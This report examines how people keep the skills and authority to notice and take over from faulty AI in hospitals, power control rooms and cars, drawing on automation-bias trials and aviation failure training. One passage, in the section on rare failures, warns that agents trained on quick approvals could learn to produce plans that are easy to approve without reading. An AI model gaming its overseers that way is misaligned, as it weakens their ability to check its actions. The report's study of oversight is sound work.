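The 62 hours are based on reading alone first adding 78 seconds per scan, the average from the studies of lung scans. The 96 hours are based on two minutes for each old scan. The department's radiologists have six spare hours a day between them, so the old scans would take up all of that time for sixteen days. Someone also has to choose the old scans and check the radiologists' answers.

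Switching off the AI for practice looks cheapest on the department's budget but is by far the worst option for patients. It might do more harm than the loss of skill it is meant to prevent. Suppose that without practice, radiologists would miss 16% of bleeds when the AI failed, instead of 8%. At 45 head scans a day, an eighteen-day outage would bring 810 scans and 81 bleeds. Lack of practice would cause the radiologists to miss six or seven more of those bleeds, whereas practising with the AI off would cause them to miss twelve each year.

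This comparison leaves out the skill's value on ordinary days, when a radiologist who has kept in practice may catch bleeds that the AI misses. That is a reason to practise, but it doesn't justify putting patients at risk when old scans are available.

The harm from practising without AI depends on how much the AI helps, and that can vary widely even for one type of AI. In the colonoscopy trial that Sánchez describes, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma by 14 percentage points. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites another randomised trial, from 2023, that found no benefit in detection. By those results, a doctor who examines 100 patients without AI could miss adenomas in anywhere from none to 14 patients in whom they would have found one with AI. A hospital should work out the figure from its own records before it sets a rota.

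Practice without AI on difficult cases is best done with simulators and old records. In an experiment reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians without AI chose the best treatment in only 47.1% of 225 decisions about complex cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AI's advice was also weaker on complex cases, so leaving it on would not necessarily have protected patients. On a simulator, physicians can get such a case wrong, find out why and try again.

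Some practice costs very little. A grid forecaster can spend twenty minutes each morning writing down a forecast before opening the AI's. The control room still uses the AI's forecast to decide which power stations to run, so customers bear no extra risk. This takes about 120 hours a year. The employer has to pay for those hours even in years when the AI never fails, which makes them vulnerable to budget cuts.

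## Noticing that the AI is wrong and taking over

Forecasters who have kept their skill must still notice that a forecast is bad before they can take over and correct it.

### The steps of a takeover

Suppose that during a heat wave, the grid's AI forecasts tomorrow's peak demand five gigawatts too low. Operators must complete six steps to take over from it successfully, and each can go wrong.

1. A sign appears. By mid-morning, today's demand is running above the AI's forecast for today. Some errors give no sign until they do harm.
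2. Someone notices. The operator may be on the phone, or may have stopped comparing the two figures because they always matched.
3. Someone decides not to trust the AI. There is usually an innocent explanation, such as a faulty meter. Some of Casner and colleagues' pilots noticed a lagging altimeter but never checked it against the others.
4. The operator rebuilds a picture of the situation, including which stations are running, which can still start in time and what the AI has already ordered. Surprise can make this very hard, as it did for the crew of Air France flight 447 in 2009.
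5. The operator acts. This fails if the operator lacks the skill or needs a manager's permission and the manager is asleep.
6. The system stabilises. The operator may overcorrect, or the AI may still be running and reverse the correction.

In an outage, staff get through the first three steps almost at once and know when the failure began. After a silent error, they have to work out how long the AI has been wrong and which of its earlier answers to recheck.

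Some silent errors are invisible to any one user. Sánchez describes a sepsis-warning model that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't tell how often the model failed overall.

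### Experiments with wrong advice

Sánchez describes two earlier experiments on automation bias with mammograms. In the first, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. In the second, ten readers looked for cancers that an AI had failed to flag. Their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI.

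Both experiments included far more errors than a working product would make, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiments show that experts are susceptible, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested 259 American clinicians on nine written cases each of patients with sudden breathing failure, asking them to decide which of three conditions to treat. They worked on the first three cases alone and had an AI for the other six. For conditions that the AI got wrong, they made the right treatment decision 62% of the time alone and 50% of the time when they saw its prediction. With the prediction, they gave more unnecessary treatments than alone (55% against 40%) and left out more necessary ones (41% against 31%). The unaided cases always came first, so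 tiredness may explain a little of the fall in accuracy.

Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73% for their reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76% of the time, compared with 91% for the others. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of both groups consulted ChatGPT.

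That trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than being misled by bad advice. The trial also had no untrained doctors, so the course may have helped without solving the problem.

The evidence of harm is clearer when experts change a right answer to a wrong one. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI. The AI improved their results overall, but in about 7% of cases its wrong estimate led them to abandon a correct one. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

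How an AI presents its answer may also affect whether people notice that it is wrong. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases. When a language model gave a single wrong diagnosis, with or without step-by-step reasoning, the radiologists gave the same diagnosis 25% to 31% of the time. When it gave a ranked list of five possibilities and the first was wrong, they chose that first option 63% to 80% of the time. The model got different cases wrong in each format, between four and seven of the 20, and some radiologists might have made the same mistakes without it. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that a list of alternatives makes people think harder.

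Automation bias may be weaker in real work than in experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many of the studies that detected it used paid online workers on tasks they knew little about. Studies of experts doing their usual kind of work found much weaker evidence or none. The trials with doctors show that experts can still have the bias, but the doctors in those trials knew that no patient would suffer.

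### Why rare failures defeat attention

People are bad at finding things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Catching the errors of an AI that is wrong once in a thousand cases is even harder.

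Checking also starts to look pointless when errors are rare. If a careful check takes two minutes and the AI is wrong once in a thousand cases, even a checker who never misses an error spends about 33 hours checking for each one they find. Someone with other work to do will learn to check less carefully, and their experience will seem to justify this nearly every day.

AI agents add to the problem by repeatedly asking for permission, which leads to what Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". Mitchell and colleagues also warn that developers may treat quick approvals as a sign of success and train the next version on them. The system could then get better at producing plans that are easy to approve without reading.

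The evidence from cars is less uniform. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes some studies reporting that drivers look away from the road much more when automation is on, and some finding that their mental workload stays about the same.

### More automation, harder failures

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. A system had a higher degree of automation if it did more of the work at a given stage of a task or also handled later stages. The stages were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Routine performance tended to be better with more automation (an average rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 would mean that performance always rose with automation). But when the automation failed and people had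 to work by hand, those who had used more automation tended to do worse (−0.34). This pattern is called the *lumberjack effect*, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

The trade-off was sharpest when the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In experiments that included this change, the correlations were 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a failure, though the second figure comes from only two experiments. This suggests that operators who still choose which power stations to run will cope better without the AI than operators who only approve its choice.

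Jamieson and Skraaning object in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that 14 of the 18 experiments used only students. One of the other four, with air traffic controllers, found no effect on any measure, including manual work after a failure. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own simulator study, licensed nuclear operators understood the situation better with more automation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that a later paper by the same critics had not properly tested the effect.

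The lumberjack effect is therefore well supported for simple laboratory tasks but uncertain for experienced crews and for generative AI. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (catlab, 2026) points out that generative AI can do all four stages at once for people with no training in the task.

### How long a takeover takes

Most measured takeover times come from driving, where researchers can switch off the automation in a simulator and time the response. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or another device, looking away from the road, or taking over for the first time in the experiment.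 They also took longer when the warning was only visual, and less time when the situation was urgent.

Drivers vary a great deal in how quickly they take over from automation. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when there was no emergency. The median time was 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. The fastest took about 2 seconds and the slowest almost 26 seconds.

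Drivers can have their hands on the wheel without being fully in control. Merat and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering. All these times also leave out much of the difficulty of a silent failure, because most of the experiments gave drivers a signal to take over.

### Working out a time budget

A human takeover is credible only if the times for all the steps add up to less than the time before harm:

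*t*(notice) + *t*(decide) + *t*(rebuild) + *t*(act) + *t*(stabilise) < *t*(harm).

The calculation should use a slow person's times, because a fallback that works for the average person fails for about half of them. Suppose takeover times have a median *m* and their logarithms follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. The time within which 99% of people finish is

*t*₉₉ = *m* × e^(2.33*σ*).

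If the times drivers need to take over follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 6 seconds and an assumed *σ* of 0.5, about 1% of takeovers take longer than 19 seconds. A car at 110 km/h travels nearly 600 metres in that time.

Now suppose that the car fails to recognise a lorry that has stopped 150 metres ahead, and the driver is reading. The car will hit the lorry in 4.9 seconds. In Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, drivers who were reading typically needed longer than that just to take the controls after a warning, and this driver gets no warning. The driver can't be expected to take over in time, so the car needs automatic braking that works even when the main software has failed to recognise the lorry.

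Control room operators have more time, but they can fail the same test. Suppose an AI managing the flow over several power lines lets one become overloaded, and the line will disconnect in ten minutes. The times below are invented and are in minutes.

| Step | Typical operator, with an alarm | Slow operator, with an alarm | Typical operator, no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 0.5 | 1 | 12 |
| Decide that the AI is wrong | 1 | 3 | 1 |
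| Rebuild the picture | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Act | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Let the flow settle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 13 | 19.5 |

Only the typical operator with an alarm finishes in time. Few people are slow at every step, so the 13-minute estimate may be too pessimistic, but tiredness or a second emergency would slow most steps at once. Acting faster wouldn't help much, because that step takes only a minute or two. The grid company would gain more from an earlier alarm, or from an automatic device that cuts some of the load and gives the operator half an hour.

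### Triggers and authority

Staff can decide faster if the organisation has written down in advance when they should stop trusting the AI. A *trigger* is a measurable condition for downgrading the AI, for example from choosing which power stations run to only suggesting them. The control room might downgrade its AI forecast whenever the forecast differs from actual demand by more than three gigawatts for two hours.

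Triggers based on totals can reveal errors that no single user would see. Suppose a hospital's AI checks 300 head scans a week and normally flags 10% of them. The weekly number of flags will vary by chance around 30, with a standard deviation of about 5. If the hospital downgrades the AI when the number falls below 15 or rises above 45, chance alone will set off the trigger only about once in seven years. If the AI starts to flag only half as many scans, the trigger will fire in a little under half of all weeks. But if the AI flags a fifth fewer, the trigger will fire in only about one week in fifty. With four-week totals, it will fire in about one period in five. To detect small losses, a radiologist needs to reread a sample of the scans that the AI passed as clear.

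A trial run can show where to set the limits. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of a Google mammography system at 12 British sites, in which the AI had no influence on patients' care. The test showed that the new data differed from the old and that the system's threshold needed adjusting. A hospital that had started using the AI without such a test might have discovered these problems only after they had affected patients.

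Triggers can't cover failures that nobody imagined, so someone on every shift needs the authority to downgrade the AI on judgement alone, without asking permission. The rota should name that person. Switching the AI back on can wait for a second opinion. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers not benefit from the output they approve, and that employers remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

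Operators with formal authority to downgrade the AI can easily lose it in practice. If a manager criticises an operator for a downgrade that proved unnecessary, the next operator will wait longer before downgrading. An organisation can instead review the decision without blame, using only what the operator knew at the time. A year without downgrades may mean that the AI worked well or that operators were afraid to intervene.

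### Displays, handover and alarms

An operator can't question a forecast without seeing the temperatures and demand behind it, so raw data should stay on the screen beside the AI's answer. This helps only if people look at the data. Rosbach's experts had the image in front of them, yet the AI's estimate influenced their final answer nearly as much as their own first answer did. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that written explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer to an AI more when its answer is harder to check.

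Gradual handover gives the person taking over more time to understand the situation. The AI might first warn that its inputs look unusual, then stop acting but keep advising, and only then switch off. *Teaming with Technology*, Johnson's meta-analysis of systems that shift work between people and machines, found healthier trust when events or the person's condition prompted the shift and the system made it visible. But gradual handover is too slow for cars and lorries, and it can leave two people each thinking that the other, or the AI, is still in charge of a task.

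Even a clearly announced handover can change people's decisions. In another part of Jabbour and colleagues' trial, the AI hid its wrong predictions and displayed a message that it was deferring to the clinician. Unnecessary treatment returned to its usual level, but clinicians left out 42% of the necessary treatments, compared with 31% when they had no AI. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had confirmed beforehand that it wasn't. The increase was 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before and 13 among the rest, but the trial was too small to compare these groups reliably. The researchers also used the answer key to choose which predictions to hide, whereas a real AI often can't detect its own errors.

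For that reason, at least one alarm should not depend on the AI. For some jobs, a pressure sensor or a simple demand limit is enough. For medical text, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a warning based on other models. In the trial, 72 doctors were given six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained serious errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three language models from different families. Those doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show which of the two cues helped. The light would also turn green for an error that all the models shared, and doctors who had learned to rely on it might then look less carefully.

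Organisations can test whether staff are paying attention by planting known errors in the AI's output, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. Staff who miss one could be given a break or retraining. Planting errors also means staff encounter them more often, which should help them to keep looking. But staff may see the planted errors as surveillance, or learn to recognise them. The organisation must also remove every one before it reaches a patient or a power station.

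### Takeovers that do harm

All these measures make people more willing to overrule the AI, even when the AI is right. At Three Mile Island, operators shut off emergency pumps that had correctly started by themselves. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an experiment on mammograms that included an unusually high share of cancers, the second reader missed 45 cancers in 1,760 readings. The AI had correctly flagged 13 of them, but the reader dismissed the flags.

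Needless takeovers become more likely as the AI improves. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10 of 1,000 cases, and a radiologist doubts 80% of its wrong answers but also 5% of its right ones. The radiologist will doubt 8 wrong answers and about 50 right ones, so about six in seven doubts will be mistaken. If the radiologist replaced every answer they doubted, patients might be worse off than if nobody had checked.

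When there is time, people who doubt the AI should check its answer before taking over. A radiologist can ask a colleague who hasn't seen the AI's answer, and a grid operator can compare the forecast with the thermometer and start one extra power station in the meantime. When there isn't time, the organisation has to decide in advance which mistake is worse. An unnecessary extra power station costs money, whereas shutting off a needed cooling pump can destroy a reactor.

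## What aviation learned from training pilots for failures

Airline pilots train in simulators where an instructor can make any gauge fail, and they practise checking a suspect instrument before they act on it. This training is relevant to AI because a faulty AI, like a faulty instrument, can keep giving believable output.

### How instrument-failure training works

The instructor either blanks an instrument or makes it give a false reading. If the reading is false, the pilot first has to notice that the readings don't fit together, then compare the suspect instrument with others. The pilot then stops using the false source and anything that depends on it, and flies by known settings instead. At a given weight and altitude, a certain nose angle (*pitch*) and engine thrust produce a certain speed, so a pilot who sets both can keep a safe speed without an airspeed reading.

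Suppose the airspeed reading falls steadily after take-off. If the aircraft were really slowing down, the controls would become less responsive and its ground speed would drop too. If neither happens, the gauge is probably wrong. A blank gauge is easier to deal with, because the pilot knows at once not to use it.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, reconstructed the flight almost second by second. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were in charge. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed.

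At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust. The copilot at the controls took over and raised the nose as far as 11 degrees, and the aircraft climbed and slowed. The speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the display was wrong for only 29 seconds. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other copilot said, "we've lost the speeds". The aircraft had been cruising with its nose about 2.5 degrees up, and holding roughly the same pitch and thrust would have kept it near its old speed.

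A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. In a stall, air meets the wings at too steep an angle and they lose lift, so the pilot has to lower the nose, but this pilot kept raising it. The warning sounded for 54 seconds and then stopped as the speed readings became invalid, although the stall was getting worse and the air was now meeting the wings at more than 40 degrees. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The recordings end 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection.

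BEA named both false airspeed readings and "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path" among the causes of the Air France 447 crash, according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). But all three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the 2008–09 training season, and the one at the controls had done it four months before the crash. Flying magazine reported that BEA asked for better simulators and more realistic exercises.

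### Rehearsed and unrehearsed emergencies

Casner and Geven, who later tested pilots' manual skills, examined emergency training with Kent Williams in 2013. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release about the work, they gave 18 active Boeing 747 pilots emergencies of the kind they practised in training, and all 18 responded correctly. When the same emergencies appeared in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) lists the emergencies as a stall, a sudden change of wind and an engine failure.

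Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* that that experiment didn't check how surprised the pilots were, which they did in their own. Twenty airline pilots practised recovering from stalls in a simulator and then met the same stall twice, once with a warning and once without. Half had the unannounced stall first. To make the unannounced stall a surprise, the researchers told the pilots they had moved on to a study of disorientation, and asked them to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttle as the stall began.

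| Step in the recovery | Pilots who did it when expecting the stall (of 20) | Pilots who did it when surprised (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic throttle early | 11 | 6 |
| Lowered the nose before doing anything else | 16 | 6 |
| Lowered the nose enough, without setting off the warning again | 10 | 5 |
| Used the trim control to help lower the nose | 9 | 3 |

Fourteen pilots completed fewer steps when surprised, and nobody completed more. They also took 4.1 seconds to react instead of 2.0, but some of that delay must come from looking away at the sickness scale. Looking away is a weaker explanation for why so many began with the wrong step.

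All the pilots recovered safely in both tests. On average, they lost about 1,500 feet when they expected the stall and only about 1,700 when it surprised them. Several also missed steps when they knew the stall was coming, so they hadn't fully mastered the procedure. Landman and colleagues accept that full mastery might protect pilots against surprise.

### Whether varied practice helps

Some of the same researchers then tested a different kind of practice. Twenty airline pilots each made 14 short flights in a simulated twin-engine light aircraft, dealing with engine and rudder failures. Before each new exercise, the researchers told ten of the pilots what would fail and how to respond, then had them repeat the exercise under the same conditions. They told the other ten only that something would fail, and varied the order and timing of the failures as well as the wind.

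The pilots with varied practice took longer to identify some of the failures during training, so an instructor might have thought they were learning less. But they did much better in the final test, in which one engine gradually lost power and the rudder then became weak. Nine of the ten landed on the runway. Of the ten pilots whose practice had been predictable, two landed on the runway and four lost control in the air.

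That difference is very large, but it comes from 20 pilots who trained for about half an hour and took the test in the same session, so nobody knows whether the benefit would have lasted a month. The researchers had also moved three pilots between groups to balance experience, so the assignment wasn't fully random.

The benefit also seems to have been specific to what the pilots had practised. In another test, the airspeed reading drifted by one knot a second, as in the example above. Pilots in both groups took about two minutes on average to identify the fault, with no reliable difference between them. The test was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but it does not support the idea that varied practice makes people better at handling every kind of surprise.

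In *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?*, Landman, Mol and colleagues later compared two ways of practising stalls and found mixed results. Twenty pilots let the aircraft slow down and watched each warning appear before they recovered. Twenty others took over a paused simulation in which the warnings began as soon as it restarted. The two groups reacted equally fast to a later surprise stall. The pilots who had watched stalls develop felt more time pressure, but they may have become better at recognising a stall. None of them mistook the shaking caused by flying too fast for a stall, whereas four pilots in the other group did. The researchers did not correct for the many comparisons they made, so some of these differences may be due to chance. They recommend using both methods. A control room could likewise have operators watch a forecast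 go wrong over several hours in one exercise and take over a shift with a bad forecast in another.

### Training people to pause

Another approach teaches pilots to manage their own startle reaction. In *Startle Effect Management*, a study for the European regulator, the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) trained 44 pilots from the airline KLM. The pilots learned to sit back, breathe and check on their colleague, then call out what they observed, interpret it, and only then decide what to do.

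Of the 19 pilots whom instructors assessed both before and after the training, 8 began by calling out their observations in the first test and 16 did so in the last. NLR reported a statistically significant improvement on this measure but not on the other five. The last test used a different emergency from the first, and every pilot received the training, so an easier emergency or familiarity with the simulator could explain some of the gain.

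The pilots gave the training 8.3 out of 10, and most said they would use the technique. Two months later, 18 of them answered a follow-up survey. Half of these had been startled or surprised in flight since the training, but only one had used the technique to control their emotions. Seven had used it in other circumstances. High ratings after a course are evidently a poor predictor of what people will do at work.

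*Startle* is the body's rapid reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a bang, while *surprise* comes from a mismatch between what people expect and what they perceive. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, tried to separate the effects of the two. They had 26 pilots sort spoken numbers into odd and even while flying eight scenarios, including a false stall alarm and a display that went blank. Pilots who reported more startle sorted the numbers more slowly, but surprise had no significant effect.

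If that result holds up, breathing exercises may matter less for AI failures than for aircraft failures, because a forecast that is five gigawatts too low doesn't startle the operator. The operator's difficulty is working out that the forecast is wrong, and calling out the facts before interpreting them could help with that.

### What regulators require

The US rule on *extended envelope training* covers flight near or beyond an aircraft's normal limits. According to *Pilots: Extended Envelope Training* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online code, airlines must give this training to every pilot for each type of aircraft, in an advanced simulator. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) lists five exercises:

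- flying slowly by hand
- flying by hand without a reliable airspeed reading
- flying a departure and an arrival by hand on instruments
- recovering from an *upset*, such as an extreme nose angle or bank
- recovering from a bounced landing

The Air France crew had to fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings, which American airline pilots must now practise. FAA guidance also recommends classroom and simulator training on both preventing upsets and recovering from them.

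According to NLR, European rules require airlines to address startle and surprise in teamwork training, upset recovery training and *evidence-based training*, in which an airline bases its exercises on problems that arise in its own operations. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, advises African airlines to give pilots upset training when they join, change aircraft or are promoted, and in their regular refresher courses.

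Regulators also set how often pilots must repeat their training. The British regulator CAA's *Pilot training review* (2017) describes intervals ranging from a year for simulator training on system failures to a three-year cycle for teamwork. Airlines decide the details. Regular tests tend to follow a standard format so that every pilot meets the same requirement, but this makes them predictable, the weakness the 2013 experiment exposed.

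It is harder to establish whether the rules have prevented accidents. Airline accidents caused by pilots mishandling a stall were already rare, and the recent good record began in 2009, four years before the FAA changed the American stall-training rules. *The Crosscheck*, an opinion column in Aviation Week, nevertheless argues that the rules clearly worked, because the only such accident since 2009 was an icing-related case in 2014. The CAA's review listed the evaluation of training courses among the gaps in knowledge.

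### A method for other fields

Other organisations can build similar exercises around their own AI. The best source of material is a log of the AI's past errors, including answers that staff overruled and disagreements with a second system. Real errors are more useful than invented ones because somebody has already found them believable. An organisation without such a log should start one before designing exercises.

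Each error should then appear in several forms. A bad demand forecast might come from a faulty thermometer in one exercise and a missing public holiday in another, so that operators practise comparing the forecast with the data behind it instead of memorising a particular mistake. Instructors should include exercises in which the AI stops, gives a plausible wrong answer, or gives a correct answer that looks odd. Without the last kind, operators will learn that they can always pass by overruling the AI.

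Hiding when a failure will come is difficult. NLR found that pilots expect something to go wrong whenever they enter a simulator, and a trick like the sickness scale probably works only once on the same person. Instructors can at least run some sessions without failures and, in other long sessions, place the failure late, when people have settled into routine work.

The debriefing should come soon afterwards, while people still remember what they were thinking. The instructor can ask them what they noticed, and when, before revealing the fault and going through the record with them. People who know the right answer may still not recognise the situation that calls for it. Geven says that such recognition skills "need to be learned".

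### A scenario for a hospital doctor

Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant that summarises patients' records and recommends doses. The log includes cases where the assistant relied on an old blood test when the laboratory had filed the new one under a different name. An instructor turns these cases into an exercise about a 71-year-old man with a serious infection. The assistant recommends a full dose of gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys, and its summary lists his kidney function as normal.

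The doctor works through six patients in an hour on a training copy of the hospital's records, without knowing which cases contain a fault. The nurse's chart shows that the man with the infection passed very little urine overnight. His level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, is three times as high in this morning's blood test as in the assistant's summary.

The doctor should notice that the chart and the summary don't fit together, and open the laboratory results to check. The doctor should then set aside the whole summary, not just correct the line about the kidneys, because the fault that hid one new result may have hidden others. Finally, the doctor chooses the treatment from the hospital's written dosing guide and phones the pharmacist. The guide serves the same purpose as a pilot's known pitch and thrust settings, because it still works when the assistant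 is wrong.

On other days the same patient can appear in other versions.

| What the assistant shows | What is true | What the doctor should do |
|---|---|---|
| Normal kidneys, full dose | The newest test shows failing kidneys | Set the summary aside and use the guide |
| Correct kidney result, more than double the right dose | The assistant read a weight in pounds as kilograms | Set the dose aside and use the guide |
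| Failing kidneys and a warning against the drug, although an older note calls them healthy | The newest test supports the assistant | Check, then accept the advice |
| Nothing | The assistant is down | Work from the records and the guide |

The instructor records when the doctor opened the laboratory results, whether they rechecked the rest of the summary, and what dose they ordered. The score should count both the errors the doctor caught and the correct advice they rejected. In the debriefing, a doctor who corrected the dose but trusted the rest of the summary could see which other results were out of date.

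A hospital can also test whether varied practice works for its own staff. It could give half its doctors varied cases and the other half predictable ones, then test everyone a month later on a fault none of them has seen. If varied practice raised the share of doctors who caught the fault from 50% to 80%, the hospital would need about 39 doctors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A small hospital would have to run the test jointly with other hospitals.

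### How far the analogy holds

Aviation has much better evidence that its simulators are realistic. *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training* describes how the FAA compared several simulations of a stalling Boeing 737. Test pilots who had stalled the real aircraft tried each one, and a model built from flight data served as the standard. A hospital has one advantage, because it can run its actual AI on old records instead of building an imitation. But it can't easily simulate how a patient would respond to the wrong drug.

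Pilots can also check a suspect airspeed reading against pitch and thrust, which determine an aircraft's speed whatever the gauge shows. Some users of AI can similarly check an answer against a dosing guide or a pressure limit, but many can't. A doctor reading an AI's draft of a complicated diagnosis, for example, may have nothing comparable. Training can teach people to check an answer only if they have something independent to check it against.

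Aircraft designs stay stable for years, and pilots who move to another type take a conversion course. According to the CAA, the course is likely to be shorter when both aircraft come from the same manufacturer. An AI supplier, however, may replace its model several times a year, and each new version may fix some errors and introduce others. Instructors can save the AI's wrong answers and keep using them in exercises after an update. A hospital could also run a short course before anyone relies on a major update, like the conversion course for a new type of aircraft.

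Airlines have to pay for this training because regulators require it and pilots can't fly without it. Doctors and many grid operators need a professional qualification, but usually not a separate one for each AI product they use. Their employers can therefore cut this kind of training in a bad year without breaking a rule.

Aviation investigators also work hard to find out what went wrong. BEA's teams took 22 months to find the wreckage of Air France 447 and recovered its recorders from a depth of 3,900 metres. Few organisations investigate an AI's mistakes as thoroughly. Most utilities can't reconstruct what their AI had read, according to the expert quoted earlier, which leaves their instructors with little material for realistic exercises.

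*Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* cites a fall in aviation's fatal accident rate from 40 per million flights in 1959 to 0.14 in a recent five-year period, and credits training. But engines, navigation and air traffic control also improved greatly, so the figures don't show how much training contributed or what similar training would do for a hospital.

The CAA's review found that airlines were turning to broader skills because they could no longer train pilots for every eventuality in a modern cockpit. This problem is worse for AI, since nobody has a complete list of the ways a new model can fail. In the experiment with varied practice, pilots improved at problems related to those they had practised, but not measurably at spotting a false airspeed reading. It therefore seems sensible to practise a few checks that would expose many different faults, such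 as comparing an AI's answer with the newest data. However, no experiment has yet shown that this prepares people for a kind of error they have never seen.

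## Drills without AI in power control rooms and hospitals

A drill without AI tests whether staff, equipment and managers can run the service together, and whether there are enough of them. Even well-trained control room operators can fail if nobody knows who may switch the AI off, or if the duty forecaster's phone number is stored on the system that has just gone down.

### Running a drill

A drill for the grid's demand forecast could go as follows.

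1. Set the aim and the limits. The aim should be a question the drill can answer, such as whether the night crew can produce tomorrow's forecast by six in the morning. The limits are the conditions under which a named person stops the drill, for example if spare generation falls below a fixed level.
2. Choose the failure. The AI can either disappear or keep running with output that has become untrustworthy, which is harder to deal with.
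3. Decide whether to switch the AI off or simulate its loss. Switching it off exposes hidden connections, such as an alarm screen that goes blank at the same time. Hiding its output is safer, because an observer can still see it and step in if the crew misses something serious. A simulator is safer still.
4. Run the drill for a set time. If the aim involves a handover between crews, the drill has to last through a shift change.
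5. Measure the results. Someone outside the crew should do this, because the crew will be busy.
6. Bring the AI back as an adviser first. The crew keeps making the decisions and compares them with the AI's advice. Someone also has to enter whatever the crew recorded by hand.
7. Fix what failed. Each problem needs a named person and a date, and the crew should repeat the part that went wrong.

Varied and surprise scenarios, triggers for switching the AI off and switch-over tests of backup machines can all form part of the same exercise.

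### Cases handled

A drill can check the dependence map's figure for how many cases people can handle. Suppose 600 scans a day arrive at a group of hospitals where nine readers work with an AI. Without it, each reader can manage 50 a day. If *a* cases arrive each day and *n* people can each handle *c* of them, the backlog after *t* days is

(*a* − *nc*) × *t* = (600 − 9 × 50) × 3 = 450 scans after 72 hours.

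The backlog grows by 150 scans a day, even though every reader is skilled. If the readers take the scans in order of arrival, one that arrives at the end of the third day will wait another full day. Even after the AI is back, if the readers can handle 630 scans a day, they will need 15 days to clear the backlog.

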